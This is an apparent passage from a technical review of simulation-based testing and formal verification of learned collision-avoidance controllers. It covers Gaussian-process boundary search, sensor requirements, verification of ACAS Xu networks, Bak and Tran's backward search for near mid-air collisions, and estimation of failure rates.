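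The researchers then checked how much of the map a search with fewer trials would have recovered. The search first tested the corners of the grid, where every ordered variable is at its lowest or highest level. It then bisected between tested points that lay on the same grid line but had different outcomes, probed the middle of the grid, and finally tested all the neighbours of every safe point. This took 631 trials, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 safe points. The other 14 lay in two sparse groups at 14 and 18 metres per second, and the search missed them although it had tried 68 points there. Missing a few safe points does little harm, but this kind of search could also miss a small group of failures inside a large safe region, which would be much worse.

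All 195 safe points are on the boundary, meaning that each is one grid step from a condition that failed. The car was not necessarily close to failing at every safe point, because a step can be as large as 4 metres per second.

### Gradual and sudden declines

On this grid, the pass rate fell from 48% to 4% between two neighbouring speeds 4 metres per second apart. Only trials at intermediate speeds could show whether it dropped sharply at one speed or declined steadily between the two.

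Other tests of learned policies have the same limitation. The three-sensor drone's success rates, for example, were reported for small and large areas, so how success changes between those sizes is unknown. In the dense-airspace tests, near mid-air collisions rose faster than traffic did. The contrast was clearest across drone scales, where MAVRL's performance declined rapidly and the newer policy's did not.

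Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. In the head-on climb example, each closing speed has a sharp threshold in detection range, from 3,650 feet at 300 feet per second to 9,950 feet at 900. If the tester samples closing speeds uniformly from that span, the average success rate is 21% with detection at 5,000 feet, 53% at 7,000 and 85% at 9,000. The average rises smoothly even though each encounter switches abruptly from failure to success. Slightly shortening the detection range makes some encounters fail and doesn't change the rest, but an engineer who saw only the average might conclude that it slightly reduces safety in every encounter.

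### Predicting untested conditions

Bisection and grids use only whether each run passed. A surrogate model can use the result of every run to predict the outcome at untested conditions. The usual choice for finding boundaries is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown results at all conditions as jointly normally distributed, with a stronger correlation between conditions that are closer together. The tester chooses a formula, called a kernel, for how the correlation falls with distance. A common one is

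$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the variation and $\ell$ is the distance over which results remain similar. Given results $\mathbf{y}$ at the tested conditions, the predicted mean and variance at a new condition $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

$K$ contains the kernel values between every pair of tested conditions, and $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between $x$ and each tested condition. The mean is a weighted sum of the known results, in which nearby tests usually have the largest weights. The variance is small near tested conditions and approaches $s^2$ far from them.

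Suppose the tester measures the safety margin, the closest separation minus the limit, and has run two tests. Detection at 2,000 metres gave a margin of −200 metres, a failure, and detection at 4,000 metres gave +300. With $s$ = 300 metres and $\ell$ = 1,000 metres, the formulas give these predictions:

| Detection range | Predicted margin $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
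| 2,500 m | −108 m | 127 m | 140 |
| 3,000 m | 53 m | 178 m | 295 |
| 4,200 m | 305 m | 58 m | −191 |
| 6,000 m | 45 m | 297 m | 537 |

The last column comes from a simple rule for choosing the next test:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \big[\,1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - L|\,\big]$$

where $L$ is the limit between safe and unsafe, here zero. The score is high where the prediction is close to the limit or very uncertain. It is positive when the limit falls inside the model's 95% range, so that the outcome is still in doubt. Of the four ranges, the rule picks 6,000 metres first because no test has been near it. If that run has a margin of +500 metres, the predictions at 2,500 and 3,000 metres hardly change, and 3,000 metres comes next. The rule thus alternates between exploring empty areas and tightening the known boundary.

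The method's weakness shows at 4,200 metres, where the prediction is more than five standard deviations above the limit, so the rule would not select a test there. If the policy failed in a narrow pocket around that point, the tester would probably miss it, and the model would still assign the area a very high probability of being safe. That probability comes from the assumed $\ell$ of 1,000 metres, not from evidence about the policy. A shorter $\ell$ would make predictions between tests less certain but would require more tests.

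### When each run gives only a pass or a failure

A safety margin isn't always available. A detector either finds the object in an image or misses it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* adapts the Gaussian process to such results by passing its output through an S-shaped curve, which turns it into a failure probability $\hat{f}(x)$ between 0 and 1. To refine the boundary, the method tests the condition

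$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \Big[\hat{f}(x)\big(1-\hat{f}(x)\big) + \lambda\hat{\sigma}(x)\Big]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$$

The product $\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})$ peaks at 0.25 when the predicted failure probability is one half, and drops to 0.09 when that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. The second term adds a bonus for uncertainty $\hat{\sigma}$, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 in the experiments. The factor $p(x)$ is the probability density of the condition in normal operation, $t$ counts the rounds of testing, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the influence of $p$ fades. If one condition is a thousand times less likely than another and $\alpha$ is 1, its relative weight is 0.001 in the first round, 0.5 in the tenth and 0.93 in the hundredth. The method therefore first traces the parts of the boundary that are most likely to occur in normal operation, then the rest.

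Each round also includes a test at a likely but uncertain condition, which can reveal new failure regions, and a test inside a predicted failure region, which helps to estimate the probability that conditions fall there. The researchers tried the method on artificial problems with two and three separate failure regions, and on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. They varied the approach angle between 1 and 7 degrees and the distance between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles, and counted a missed runway as a failure. A tester could use the same method to map the failure regions of a network that detects other aircraft, although missing an aircraft in a single image would not necessarily lead to a collision.

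The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes fitting take about eight times as long. This is one reason to choose each test carefully.

Each run is more informative when the simulator records a margin. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, tested a small high-speed vessel's collision-avoidance system, which they do not describe as learned. They used temporal logic to write requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and obeying the collision regulations, so every simulation produced a robustness score. A Gaussian process predicted the scores of untested encounters and guided the choice of the next one to simulate. They report that the method completed the verification in a feasible time and found violations that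 would be hard to detect by hand or by brute force. Because the regulations are written as formulas, a tester can also map where the ship starts to break them.

### Where a small change alters the behaviour

A vehicle can fail in several ways, and the boundaries between different kinds of behaviour can help an engineer understand its decisions. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) describe the Range Adversarial Planning Tool in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. The tool looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the test causes a large change in the result. The paper does not describe the vehicle's planning software as learned.

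In one example, an underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint without hitting obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. With one obstacle at 0.80 on the map's scale, the vehicle collides. Moving that obstacle to 0.79 gives the vehicle room to avoid it, but the planner estimates that the detour is too long for the remaining fuel, so the vehicle returns safely without reaching the waypoint. Comparing the two runs shows which decision changed, which can't be learned from the collision alone.

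The tool first uses a surrogate model to choose new tests where neighbouring results differ a lot and earlier tests are far away. It then uses a clustering algorithm to group the runs by their scores, and returns pairs of similar tests that fall into different groups. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) illustrates this with four groups: the vehicle reaches both the waypoint and the recovery point, only the waypoint, only the recovery point, or neither. The tool's tests also formed the basis for trials with a real vehicle at the Keyport naval testing facility. These trials covered five boundaries, including those for entering a forbidden area and abandoning the mission.

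The early version assumed that the same test always gives the same result. To see what happens when results vary, Mullins and colleagues simulated random currents and drift in the vehicle's navigation, and ran 40,000 tests ten times each. Three runs of one test had three different outcomes: complete success, a safe return without completing the mission, and a completed mission that broke a safety rule. The vehicle could detect obstacles with its sonar but had to rely on its estimated position to stay out of forbidden areas, and the planner did not allow for errors in that estimate. The probability of a safe run changed gradually as the forbidden area was placed farther north, so the boundary was a band rather than a line.

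The adaptive search is less useful when the band is wide. On artificial problems modelled on the simulation, it placed more of its tests near the boundary than a Sobol sequence did, but this advantage shrank as the band widened. When the band's standard deviation reached 0.35, the adaptive search spread its tests as evenly as the Sobol sequence. At that width, nearly every condition could produce more than one outcome, so there was no distinct boundary to find.

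### Conditions that have no natural order

A Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two conditions are, which is obvious for distances and speeds but not for fog, snow and heavy rain. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) use a language model to convert descriptions of conditions into coordinates, so that similar descriptions are close together. They tested AirTrack, a learned system that detects and tracks other aircraft in camera images, over 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. They used a language model to propose most of the tests, but overrode some of its choices using Gaussian process predictions of where failures were likely. This found failures faster than overriding the choices at random.

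The method depends on failures forming a pattern. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise coloured digits and left some colour-digit combinations out of the training data. The search found the resulting failures much faster when a whole colour or digit was missing than when ten random combinations were. The researchers warn that the search can miss disjoint failures, just as tests at two ranges can miss a narrow pocket of failures between them. Some of the aircraft failures may also come from unrealistic images, because an image generator produced the backgrounds and the 1,440 combinations include odd ones such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky.

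### From thresholds to sensor requirements

Engineers can turn a measured threshold into a requirement for a component. In the head-on climb example, a system designed for closing speeds of up to 700 feet per second needs a sensor that detects the intruder at more than 7,850 feet. If the best available sensor reaches only 7,000 feet, the designers must either cut the response delay to less than 3.8 seconds, perhaps by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, or restrict the system to slower traffic.

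Most sensors do not have a single detection range. Suppose a learned policy needs a track of the intruder by 3,400 metres, the closing speed is 200 metres per second, and the tracker needs three detections. A camera that takes one image a second and covers the 1,600 metres before that point gets eight images. If it detects the intruder in half of its images, it gets at least three detections in 86% of encounters. Starting 1,000 metres earlier raises this to 99%, and improving the detection rate to 80% at the original range raises it to more than 99%. The requirement is therefore a boundary in two variables, starting range and detection rate, and the designers can choose the cheapest point on its safe side. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a camera that loses an aircraft against a cloud may miss it in every image.

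Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, formalise this idea. If $\eta$ is a set of sensor characteristics, such as detection probability and field of view, the acceptable set is

$$I = \{\eta : P_{\text{fail}}(\eta) < \gamma\}$$

where $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure probability of the complete system in simulation and $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable value. They first applied it to a pendulum that a controller keeps upright using camera images. The two characteristics were the errors in the estimated angle and angular speed, and the pendulum was allowed to fail in up to 10% of runs. A grid of 21 by 21 error levels with 10,000 runs each took 4.41 million runs. A Gaussian process found most of the acceptable set after 5,000.

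Their method accepts a combination of error levels only if

$$\mu(\eta) + \beta\,\sigma(\eta) \le \gamma$$

where $\beta$ is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. A predicted failure probability of 7% with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point passes, because 7 + 1.64 is below 10. With an uncertainty of 3 points, the same prediction does not pass, and the designers need either more tests or a better sensor. Errors in the model then mostly lead to requirements that are too strict, which is the safer kind of mistake.

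The researchers also tried a method based on the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model of a gambler choosing among slot machines. The method treats each combination as a machine and, after every run, chooses the combination where another run would be most useful. A combination with no failures qualifies after 28 runs, while one close to the limit may need hundreds. The bandit doesn't use results from neighbouring combinations, so its map was patchier than the Gaussian process's, and it wrongly accepted one combination near the edge. On a camera-based aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the researchers reported that combining the two methods was more accurate and efficient than using either alone. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues suggest using surrogate models to derive requirements for the radar and cameras that must detect gliders and other aircraft without transponders.

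A limit on average error can still be misleading, because the same error matters more in some situations than in others. Misjudging an aircraft's altitude may have no effect when it is five miles away, but could reverse the advisory 20 seconds before a collision. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) scores each perception error by its effect on the safety of the whole system, and uses the scores to train the detector and choose its training data. In a camera-based system for detecting and avoiding aircraft, this improved safety by 37% over a baseline. The method does not yet cover perception systems that filter successive measurements into a track, as ACAS X does.

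## Checking neural network controllers exhaustively

Software can check a trained neural network on every input in a range at once, because the network is a fixed mathematical function built from simple pieces. Such a check can find failure regions that sampling might miss between two runs. Researchers developed much of this software using one example, a set of small networks that imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu.

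### From one table to 45 networks

The ACAS Xu table for turns is too large for ordinary avionics. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes how engineers shrank it from hundreds of gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes by removing entries that barely differed from their neighbours. The smaller table still held 120 million situations, with a score for each of five advisories. A recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

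Neural networks reduced the 2 gigabytes to about 5 megabytes. The researchers trained 45 of them, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are close vertically (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes the remaining five inputs: the distance, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second.

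The network copies the table imperfectly. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained similar networks on a table for small drones. These networks chose the right advisory in 94.4% of the table's 121 million states, which left nearly 7 million errors. Many of those errors may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but we can't tell from the average accuracy whether any of them leads to a collision.

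### How a solver checks one decision

An open-loop check tests whether a single decision of the network satisfies a property, without following what the aircraft does next. Ten such properties became the standard test for the ACAS Xu networks. One requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship.

Solvers can decide such questions because each neuron does something simple. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. An invented network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two neurons shows how this helps. Let $d$ be the margin by which the network prefers turning to not turning:

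$$d(x) = 0.15 - \max(0,\,x-0.4) + 2\max(0,\,x-0.6)$$

The property is that $d$ stays positive over the whole range. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 0.15, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35, so all five pass. A solver instead considers which neurons are on. For each combination, the formula reduces to a straight line:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Range of $x$ | $d(x)$ | Where the property fails |
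|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.4 | 0.15 | nowhere |
| on | off | 0.4 to 0.6 | $0.55 - x$ | from 0.55 |
| on | on | 0.6 to 1 | $x - 0.65$ | up to 0.65 |
| off | on | impossible | | |

The network therefore fails for $x$ between 0.55 and 0.65, and none of the five tests fell in that interval. If no row had contained a failure, the table would have proved that the network does not fail for any value of $x$.

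An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so about $10^{90}$ on-off combinations, far too many to list. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints. It first allows values that violate the neurons' on-off rule, then repairs the violations, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing. It returns either an input that violates the property being checked or a proof that none exists. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size.

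Many newer tools work with bounds instead, using branch and bound, a method that *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes. In the toy network, the first maximum is at most 0.6 and the second is at least 0, so $d$ is at least −0.45. This bound is too loose to prove anything, so the tool halves the range. Between 0 and 0.5, the first maximum is at most 0.1, so $d$ is at least 0.05, which proves that half. The tool keeps splitting the other half until it has proved every piece or found a failing input. Graphics processors can bound many pieces at once, which lets these tools handle much larger networks.

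### Thousands of unsafe advisories

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used Reluplex on VerticalCAS, a notional system that advises pilots to climb or descend and is loosely based on an early ACAS Xa prototype. They computed an optimised table and trained nine networks to imitate it, one for each previous advisory.

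An advisory that would cause a collision if the pilot followed it to the end may be harmless if the system can still change it a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, a stronger or reversed advisory could still prevent an NMAC. A network fails the check if it gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one is available. If the pilot responds at once, a system that never fails in this way will avoid every intruder that starts in the safeable region, so checking single decisions can give a guarantee about the whole encounter.

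The edges of these regions are curved, but Reluplex can only handle straight ones, so the researchers replaced the curves with short line segments and cut the regions into slices. This gave 42,032 queries. In 11 hours the solver found 3,957 counterexamples, in 9.4% of the queries (the paper prints 9.14%). In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict". When the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", failures were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft would be close horizontally.

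The 9.4% is a share of slices and does not measure how often a flight would meet such a situation. The failures also differ in seriousness. In some, the network gave no alert although a collision was imminent. Others occurred where the advice has to switch from a descent to a climb at one exact point, and a network that switches even slightly to one side of it fails. Julian and colleagues consider this requirement too strict and propose checking only situations in which at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network some room to switch. The number of counterexamples hardly changed in another 143,048 queries that used line segments of different lengths.

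Networks trained by reinforcement learning, without a table to copy, can do worse. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues checked a tiny network with two layers of 16 neurons. They used a simplified game in which the intruder manoeuvres to hit the ownship. They divided the game's situations into 23.2 million cells and identified the 185,000 in which the ownship must act correctly at once to be sure of escaping. The solver proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these (12%) and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered any of the 185,000 critical cells, so a random test would seldom put the network in the situations where its choice matters most.

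### Networks with errors but no reachable collision

Irfan and colleagues checked their small-drone networks both ways. They had trained 50 of them on an early prototype of ACAS sXu. The open-loop part concerned local robustness, which requires that a small change in the input does not change the advisory:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{advisory}(x) = \text{advisory}(x')$$

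A useful policy has to change its advisory somewhere, so the researchers grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and left out the borders between groups. A solver then checked whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. Where it did not, they split the box to measure how much of it the network got wrong. They tested about 1% of the boxes from 45 of the networks. The median network was right in 99.66% of the tested volume, but the worst in only 67%.

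The closed-loop part followed whole encounters. The researchers divided all relative positions and headings into cells and marked every cell where an intruder could first appear. For each marked cell, a solver found every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The software then moved both aircraft forward one second under each of those advisories and marked every cell they might reach. It repeated this until the aircraft were at the same altitude.

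Marking whole cells overestimates where the aircraft can go. If no marked cell contains an NMAC, none is possible under the assumptions, but a marked NMAC cell may be one the aircraft cannot reach. With 6.9 million cells, the result was inconclusive. With 34.6 million, the researchers proved that, despite the networks' errors, the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally once they reached the same altitude.

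This proof covers a narrow set of encounters. The ownship always flies at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, and both turn at exactly the expected rates. When the turn rates could be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475 feet, below the 500-foot limit, so the proof failed. For encounters that begin at the same altitude, the proof held with errors of up to 0.5 degrees per second. The original table had a smaller guaranteed separation than the networks in most of these tests, but that does not show that the networks are safer. Each figure is a guaranteed minimum, and a looser approximation can lower it without any change in how the aircraft fly.

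Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied closed-loop analysis to the larger ACAS Xu networks. They chose ten encounters at equal altitude with fixed speeds, and let the ownship start anywhere in a box 10,000 feet by 400 feet. Two tools proved all ten safe. One needed an average of 172 seconds per encounter and the other about 39 hours. In one of the ten, an intruder at 900 feet per second overtakes an ownship at 463. Two members of the team later found that the same networks fail in a more extreme version of this encounter.

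### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe over their whole operating range. This range covers ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and every angle of approach. They worked backwards from the collision states, which occupy a much smaller space than the possible starting states that a forward analysis has to cover.

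They also simplified the problem by rounding the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft to a grid before the network receives them, initially with steps of 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second. Every situation in a grid cell then produces the same advisory, so running the network once per cell is enough. Because this doesn't require a solver that analyzes the neurons, the method works with a network of any size or design.

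Only the relative positions matter, so the researchers could fix the intruder at one point, flying east, at the moment of the NMAC. Four position cells cover the 500-foot circle around it. Combining them with 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, five previous advisories, and either level or converging altitudes gives

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

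starting partitions.

For each partition, the software calculates where both aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the network in every grid cell they could have occupied and keeps only the cells where the network gives the advisory that leads to the NMAC. Suppose the last advisory was a weak left turn and the aircraft could have come from any of three cells. If the network gives a weak left turn in two of them and a strong right turn in the third, the software discards the third, because the ownship would have turned right from there.

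The software repeats this from the remaining cells, one second further back each time. If no cells remain, no encounter leads to that NMAC. If it reaches a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system starts to act, the software has found a complete path from an ordinary start to an NMAC.

A path to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in the rounded system might not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran simulated the original networks from each path's starting state, without rounding. If the NMAC disappeared, they halved one of the grid steps and searched again. Each failure they report therefore occurred with the original networks in their simulation.

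### Near collisions within a minute

The attempt at a full proof usually failed in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The table below lists the four failures that Bak and Tran publish in detail. The straight-path distances are how close the aircraft would have come without turning, calculated from the published starting positions, headings and speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Closest approach on straight paths | Distance at the NMAC |
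|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn begins at maximum range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | about 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | about 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, altitudes converging | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | about 4,740 ft | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | about 75 ft | under 500 ft |

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind at nearly ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path and moving away from it. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system orders a weak right turn and keeps the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds. At the ownship's speed and turn rate, a quarter circle moves it about 4,400 feet sideways, almost exactly the distance that would have separated the two aircraft without the turn. The ownship turns through 88 degrees and arrives in front of the intruder.

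The system therefore caused a near collision that would not have happened without it. Bak and Tran point out that a good risk ratio can hide such cases. Each advisory in the sequence called for only a gentle turn, and an open-loop check of any one of them might well have found nothing wrong.

In the first encounter in the table, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but an NMAC still follows. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by letting the turn start earlier. The choice of turn seems at least as important. The system mostly orders weak right turns, which bring the ownship to the intruder's path just as the intruder arrives. In the study's aircraft model, a strong right turn held from the first alert would have kept the ownship more than 2,500 feet from that path.

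The slow-intruder case points to a defect that engineers could fix. The encounter lasts 159 seconds, and a few seconds before the NMAC the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle that gives the network the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Irfan and colleagues' networks take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, which do not jump.

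### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next asked whether a fast ownship would be safe. They limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The software checked 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. Under the study's assumptions, the rounded system is therefore safe at these ownship speeds for every intruder speed and angle of approach.

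The proof did not cover speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. In that range, the researchers refined the grid until they found a failure of the original networks, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second. The two aircraft start at different altitudes and will reach the same one after 75 seconds. On straight paths, they would pass about 4,740 feet apart after 39 seconds, while still at different altitudes. Instead, the system orders right turns for more than a minute, which bring the ownship onto nearly the same heading as the intruder. The two are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. This is another near collision that the system caused, though the separation is only 1.5 feet below the 500-foot threshold.

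The result narrows down a speed limit that holds for all encounters, whereas the earlier threshold examples each covered one geometry. Failures exist at 964.1 feet per second, and none exist in the rounded system at 1,000 feet per second or above. It is not known whether failures exist between those speeds. The limit has little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise.

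The method is also fast. An earlier proof for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks, took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on 128 virtual processors. But the HorizontalCAS method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran left out.

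### What random runs would have found

Bak and Tran also tested the same networks with random simulations. They sampled starting conditions uniformly from the operating range, in batches of 1.5 million runs, and repeated each test 100 times. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 failures on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one failure in 14 batches. Failures with converging altitudes are much harder to find by chance because the aircraft must be close horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude.

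The paper says that the intruder was usually slow and the ownship fast in the equal-altitude failures. But the average speeds it reports are the reverse, with the intruder at 997.8 feet per second and the ownship at 133.4.

Random testing also understated the range of speeds at which the networks fail. At equal altitude, the fastest ownship in a randomly found failure flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure at 882. With converging altitudes, the figures were 343 and 964. A tester with only the random results, from 300 million runs in all, might have concluded that the networks were safe when the ownship flew faster than about 450 feet per second. The slowest intruder in a random failure flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with one at 390.

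### Ideal conditions

The study assumes perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Because these conditions are easier than any real flight, they make the networks' failures more convincing but the proof less so.

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) show how much the collision rate depends on whether the intruder flies straight. They ran a million random encounters at equal altitude for each of five intruder behaviours. The networks had about 8 collisions per million with a straight-flying intruder and between 411 and 599 with an intruder that held a constant turn, which is 50 to 75 times as many. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. These figures treat the results in the paper's table as percentages, following its heading. The caption calls them collisions per million runs, but that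 would mean a fraction of one collision in a million runs.

The proof also applies only to the rounded system. The original networks receive exact values, so they may give a different advisory elsewhere in a 250-foot cell than at its centre. An engineer could remove this difference by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, though this would probably reduce performance slightly. Bak and Tran suggest that doing so might make certification easier.

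The analysis could also miss an NMAC, because it checks for one only once a second and fast aircraft could pass through the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran noted that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of positions to cover the movement between checks. The intruder also has to start outside the system's range, so the proof does not cover an aircraft that the sensors first detect when it is already close.

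These networks imitate an early prototype, so the failures Bak and Tran found do not show that the standardised ACAS Xu tables or newer networks would have the same defects. The tail chase might come from the table the networks copied or from an error in copying it, and Bak and Tran did not run the table to find out.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Open-loop checking of the ACAS Xu networks has become routine. Reluplex originally took from seconds to days to check a property, and some checks never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes the same ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for 186 problems. Each tool has 116 seconds per problem. The networks were still among the benchmarks a year later, alongside far larger image-recognition networks.

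Recent work has also shown that a proof can depend on how a computer rounds numbers. Most verification tools model exact arithmetic, but computers work with a limited number of digits. Near the border between two advisories, the small rounding difference can change the result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only approximately, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it.

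The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network themselves. If its output misses the output conditions by no more than 0.0001, they still award the points but do not treat the result as disproving another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can depend on the software and processor used. An avionics computer would raise the same problem, so a proof carries over to it most safely if it shows a margin between the scores of the best and second-best advisories.

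Other researchers have tried to describe what a network does, not just whether it breaks a rule. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool of the same name that extracts rules for when an ACAS Xu network gives each advisory. The rules refer to the values of neurons in a middle layer, so an engineer still has to work out which flight conditions they correspond to. Christensen and colleagues compared simplified networks with their source tables at every grid point, so that the system can fall back on the table wherever the two disagree.

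Verifying whole encounters remains difficult. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged full closed-loop verification of the ACAS Xu networks out of reach and published a series of easier problems as steps towards it. Bak and Tran's rounding method had covered the full range of speeds and angles, but each added input multiplies the number of cells, so the method may not suit controllers with many more inputs. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle.

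Akinwande and colleagues try to bring the speed of open-loop tools to closed-loop problems. Many existing tools analyse the network and the vehicle's motion separately and lose the relationship between them. Suppose a network commands a left turn only when the intruder is on the right. A tool that records only that the intruder may be on either side and that the turn may go either way has to consider left turns towards an intruder on the left, which never happen. Over dozens of seconds, such impossible cases accumulate until the proof fails. Akinwande and colleagues instead put every time step of the network and the motion into one large calculation, bound it as a whole, and split it wherever the bounds are too loose. They report significant improvements over earlier tools on nonlinear control problems.

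A proof or a counterexample also doesn't show how much a failure matters. A verifier reports "property violated" whether the network fails in four cells in a corner of the operating range or in a tenth of all situations. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) assigns probabilities to the inputs and calculates lower and upper limits on the chance that an ACAS Xu network breaks one of the ten properties. It divides the inputs into regions that certainly satisfy the property, regions that certainly break it, and undecided regions. The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the undecided regions. This gap was smaller than with ProbStar, an earlier tool, in a similar running time. A simpler branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every network tested. The calculated limits apply to single decisions, not whole encounters.

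## Estimating how often failures occur

After finding a failure region, a tester still needs to estimate how often real traffic would enter it. The failure probability is the total probability of all failing encounters under the encounter model, so a large region that aircraft rarely enter can contribute less than a small one they enter often. When disturbances change every second, testers don't have a complete map of the failure region, so they estimate this probability from simulated encounters.

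Mid-air collisions are too rare for anyone to tell from accident records whether a new system has cut the risk by a fifth. Katz and colleagues put the rate for large jets at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, which means roughly one collision every nine years.

### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest estimate comes from drawing $n$ encounters at random from the encounter model and dividing the number of failures by $n$. If the true failure probability is $P$, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is

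$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, because the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{nP}$, where $nP$ is the expected number of failures in $n$ runs. One published rate for ACAS Xa is 1.744 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, it takes about 573,000 runs to get 100 failures. Halving the error to 5% takes four times as many runs.

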